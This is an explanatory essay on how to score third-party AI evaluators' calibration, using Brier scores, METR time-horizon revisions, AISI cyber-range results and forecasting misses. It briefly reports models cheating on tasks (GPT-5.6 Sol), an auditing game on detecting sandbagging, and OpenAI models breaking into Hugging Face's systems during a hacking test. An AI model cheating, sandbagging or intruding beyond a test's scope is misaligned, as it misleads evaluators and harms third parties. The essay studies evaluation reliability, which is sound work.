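*Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, by Buck of the research group Redwood, argues that readers can reasonably accept a plainly stated fact they can't check, such as the number of runs, but learn much less from an evaluator who says only that, based on private facts, things look fine. Buck also asks how an assessor should score a company that won't disclose something. A low score encourages disclosure, but the company can dismiss it as uninformed, as some Google DeepMind staff did when a ratings project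 marked Google down on security for nondisclosure.

Publishing the whole chain of claims would avoid much of this difficulty. The evaluator would list each step, its probability and whether the supporting evidence is public, without revealing the private evidence. Readers could then replace any number they distrust. In the running example, a reader who saw only a 50% chance that the model wasn't sandbagging would get a product of 31% instead of 60%, and would know which private evidence to ask about.

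## Have evaluators' confident claims turned out to be right?

An evaluator can combine its doubts carefully and still be overconfident. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) describes two hypothetical organisations that both report 95% confidence that an AI system is operating safely. Decisions made at that confidence level prove correct about 95% of the time at one organisation and only 65% at the other. Their reports could look identical, so to tell the organisations apart, a reader would need a list of each one's past statements, the confidence attached to each statement, and what happened afterwards.

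### The Brier score

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way to score such a list in 1950, for weather forecasts. Each claim gets an outcome *o* of 1 if it proves true and 0 if it proves false. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome, over *N* claims:

*B* = [(*p*₁ − *o*₁)² + … + (*p*_N − *o*_N)²]/*N*

Lower is better. A perfect record scores 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

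Suppose two evaluators judge the same ten claims, and seven prove true. The cautious evaluator gives every claim 60%. Each true claim adds (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 and each false one adds 0.36, so the average is 0.22. The overconfident evaluator gives every claim 95%. The true claims add almost nothing, but each false one adds 0.90, so the average is 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 an evaluator would get by giving every claim 50%.

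The cautious evaluator would have done slightly better with 70%, which scores 0.21. A third evaluator could do better still by distinguishing the claims that are likely to be true from those that aren't. If it gives 90% to seven claims, six of which prove true, and 20% to the other three, one of which proves true, it scores 0.16.

Ten claims are too few to judge an evaluator. Even with twenty claims made with 95% confidence, an evaluator who is actually right 80% of the time has only a 59% chance of making four or more mistakes, which is enough to be clearly suspicious. Claims that fail for the same reason provide even less information. In one week, a new elicitation method might overturn five claims that a model lacks a capability, and that would be closer to one mistake than to five.

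### Why there is so little to score

The auditing game, in which a team tried to identify sandbagging models, is a rare case where evaluators stated probabilities and the right answers are known. The team's five estimates had a Brier score of 0.63 after the first phase and 0.45 after the second, both worse than if it had answered 50% for every model. But the rules encouraged extreme answers, and there were only five models.

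Ordinary capability claims are harder to score, partly because phrases like "can't rule out" and "very low risk" don't give a probability to compare with the outcome. For example, no AI takeover happened in the six months that METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max covered, but that was the likely outcome whatever probability METR had in mind.

Evaluators also rarely go back to check whether their claims were right. METR lists 15 evaluation reports on its website, dated from March 2023 to September 2026, but the list doesn't show which conclusions turned out to be right. Its record of time horizons is also incomplete, because METR publishes a figure only when the model is public and it has an estimate it is confident in. Its page lists GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the models without a figure.

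A model may be unavailable by the time someone wants to check a claim about it. When METR changed its task set in early 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to the software around them, and some were too far behind the best models to be worth the effort.

### What would prove a claim wrong?

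Three kinds of event can make an old claim look mistaken, but only the first can refute a claim about a particular model. First, someone may get the same model to do more than the evaluator reported. Second, a newer model may pass a test that the old one failed, which shows that the claim no longer describes the best available models. Third, a forecast's date may pass without the forecast coming true, which shows that someone misjudged the pace of progress.

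### The same model, measured again

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives old and new estimates for seven models. The horizons are in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Old estimate | New estimate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
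| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

Six of the seven new estimates fall inside the old intervals, and the other, for the later GPT-4, falls just below its interval. This is a weak test of the intervals, because 155 of the 228 tasks in the new set came from the old one, some of them revised. A flaw in the shared tasks would affect both the old and new estimates. METR attributes the changes in the estimates mainly to the different tasks and to random variation between runs, so the rise for GPT-5 doesn't mean that METR discovered a hidden ability. The table shows that a single best estimate can move by half when the tasks change.

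In March, METR (2026) reported a mistake in its calculation. An extra term in the formula had made the fitted curves too shallow, and removing it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The original intervals couldn't have revealed this, because every resample used the same formula. METR also tried other reasonable methods, and most lowered the horizons of recent models further. Leaving out publicly available tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, though METR suspects this mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. The results generally stayed within the published intervals, which were very wide.

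GPT-4 Turbo is a clearer case of testers underestimating a model, because it exploited far more software flaws once it had the Naptime scaffold. Any claim that the model could exploit only a few of those flaws was therefore wrong, though a claim limited to the original scaffold could still be right.

A more recent case is harder to interpret. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an internal hacking test. Both models had reduced refusals. OpenAI had rated Sol "High" for cybersecurity, one level below "Critical" (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). The break-in doesn't clearly show that this rating was too low, because OpenAI's technical report attributes the intrusion primarily to the unreleased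 model, which leaves open what Sol could have done alone. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that benchmarks and expert assessments had already given good reason to expect this level of ability, so the incident is weak evidence that evaluators had missed something.

### A successor passes the test

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, simulates a company network with stronger defences than the earlier ranges and no planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12.

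These results don't refute the finding about Sol, because Sol is a different model. If anything, they make Sol's failures more informative by showing that the range was solvable. But they don't show that Sol lacked the ability altogether. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

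The contrast between never and always finishing an attack also exaggerates the difference in skill. If an attack has 20 steps, a model that completes each step 80% of the time will finish about 1% of its attempts, and one that completes each step 99% of the time will finish 82%. Irregular found a smaller gap on separate challenges. Sol solved 17% of the challenges Irregular classed as hard, and GPT-6 Astra solved 39%. Neither solved any in the top category, "Elite".

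*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) summarises several caveats that AISI attached to the Astra results. The models' safeguards were off. The network had automated protection, but no person or AI system responded to the attack. AISI had turned off a Windows security feature because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked recent security updates. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, and the models only had to recover the scrambled form of one administrator's password. A misconfigured router also let them pose as machines inside the network and reach protected services directly.

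These results therefore support the claim that both Astra models can take over a small, hardened, undefended network from a favourable starting position. Even so, they show the danger of reading too much into a report that something wasn't observed. Irregular had stated that it observed no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets. AISI's result doesn't contradict that statement, because the targets were different, but a reader who had shortened it to "Astra can't attack hardened systems" would have been wrong.

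### Forecasts that came due

AISI misjudged how long its Zero Energy range would go unsolved. It spent five months building the range, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it. Constantin quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Thesis9 adds that AISI has repeatedly revised its forecasts upwards this year. Well-calibrated forecasters often change their minds, but they shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the next change. A run of upward revisions suggests that the earlier forecasts were too low.

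Outside forecasters have made the same mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, on when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments. Most said after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched that team by April 2025. An error of more than five years is large, but the forecasts all concerned one outcome, so they can't show how well calibrated the forecasters are in general.

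The Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 update, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, provides similar evidence. Panellists predicted the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The median was 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. Before the survey closed in May, METR measured Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes, with more than seven months left in the year. The panel's other forecasts will take much longer to check. For example, its median expert expects that by 2050 AI will outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

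Forecasters erred in the opposite direction when they overestimated how well novices would do laboratory work with help from language models. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results of a randomised trial in which 153 novices had eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The median forecast was that 27% of those with language models and the internet would succeed. Only 5.2% did, about four people, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone. With so few successes, the true rate could be as high as 13%, still less than half the forecast.

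Forecasters underestimated how soon a model would match experts on a written test and overestimated how much models would help beginners with laboratory work. Evaluators can't correct for both errors by assuming that models are always more capable than they seem.

In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR also forecast that OpenAI's models would very probably still have time horizons below 13 hours 25 minutes in April 2026. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it treated cheating. According to the technology news site eWeek (2026), Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours if runs with cheating count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. The lower figure is within METR's forecast limit, two months after the forecast date. The higher one is far outside the range METR could measure reliably, as METR had warned in May that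 estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time. It would therefore have struggled to show that a model had passed the 20 hours it used as a safety margin.

### How to build a record

A claim needs a clear test before anyone can score it. In the running example, the evaluator said it was "likely (55–80%)" that a skilled user with a month to improve the prompts and tools would take over similar networks in fewer than 1 in 20 attempts. A version that others could score might read:

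> If an outside team spends a month improving the prompts and tools, and then makes 60 attempts on similar networks before 1 June 2027, we think there is a 70% chance that the model will take over the network in fewer than three of those attempts.

This claim would add 0.09 to the evaluator's total if true and 0.49 if false. It is about the number of takeovers because people can count those but can't observe the true success rate directly.

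The date gives the claim an end point and limits how long readers should rely on it. Srivastava and Sah argue that evidence about AI loses value as models, users and circumstances change, so organisations should renew it as quickly as it goes out of date. Their example has confidence decaying exponentially, but they acknowledge that real changes are often sudden. If the claim is that a model can't do something, the sudden change might be the release of a better scaffold.

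They also suggest that evaluators reserve some tests to check their confidence later. For capability claims, an outside team should run these tests, since an evaluator that has claimed a model can't do something has little reason to try hard to prove itself wrong. The team could choose which claims to retest at random, because retesting only the suspicious ones would make the evaluator's record look worse than it was. Developers would have to keep old models available for these retests.

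Backtesting, another of their suggestions, doesn't require years of waiting. METR could apply its forecasting method to the data it had in mid-2024, predict the next six months, and repeat this for later dates. It could then count how often its 95% ranges contained the result. The main risk is that people who already know the results may adjust the method to fit them.

Srivastava and Sah don't offer a complete method for scoring evaluators. They define confidence as how well the evidence supports a decision, such as releasing a model, not the probability that a claim is true. This makes calibration harder to check, because people can agree on what happened and still disagree about whether the release was right. A capability claim with a stated test avoids disagreement over whether a decision was right.

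Scores can also show whose judgement to trust. Parry and colleagues used a scoring rule for forecasts of quantities to rank their forecasters on 12 questions with known answers. The 15 most accurate were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, and none came from the virologist group.

### Would scoring reward timid claims?

An evaluator who expects a score might move every probability towards 50% to avoid an embarrassing miss. The Brier score discourages this because it is a proper scoring rule, which means that people get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. If an evaluator believes a claim has probability *q* but states *p*, its expected score is

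*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The second term doesn't depend on what the evaluator says, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *q*. Someone who is 90% sure expects a score of 0.09 if they say 90% and 0.18 if they say 60%. Exaggerating also worsens the expected score. By contrast, the auditing game counted any estimate between 50% and 90% as wrong, so a team that was 80% sure would be marked wrong for saying so.

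A proper scoring rule doesn't stop evaluators from choosing easy claims. An evaluator who gives 99% to a hundred statements about what weak old models can't do will get an excellent score and tell readers nothing useful. To prevent this, someone other than the evaluators could write a common list of questions for all of them to answer, and score any question they skip as if they had said 50%. Readers could then compare evaluators on the same questions.

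Evaluators may also want to raise their estimates of the probability that a model has a dangerous capability, because missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. That caution belongs in the rule for when to add safeguards rather than in the stated probability.

The Brier score barely distinguishes between very small probabilities. If an evaluator gives a capability a 1% chance and the model turns out to have it, the score is 0.98. If the evaluator had given it a 0.01% chance, the score would have been 0.9998, although that estimate was far more wrong. The logarithmic score, which is also proper, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so the penalties are 4.6 and 9.2. But either score can be used only when outcomes are known, and an evaluator would have to make about 7,000 independent claims at 1 in 10,000 to have even odds of seeing at least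 one of those events happen.
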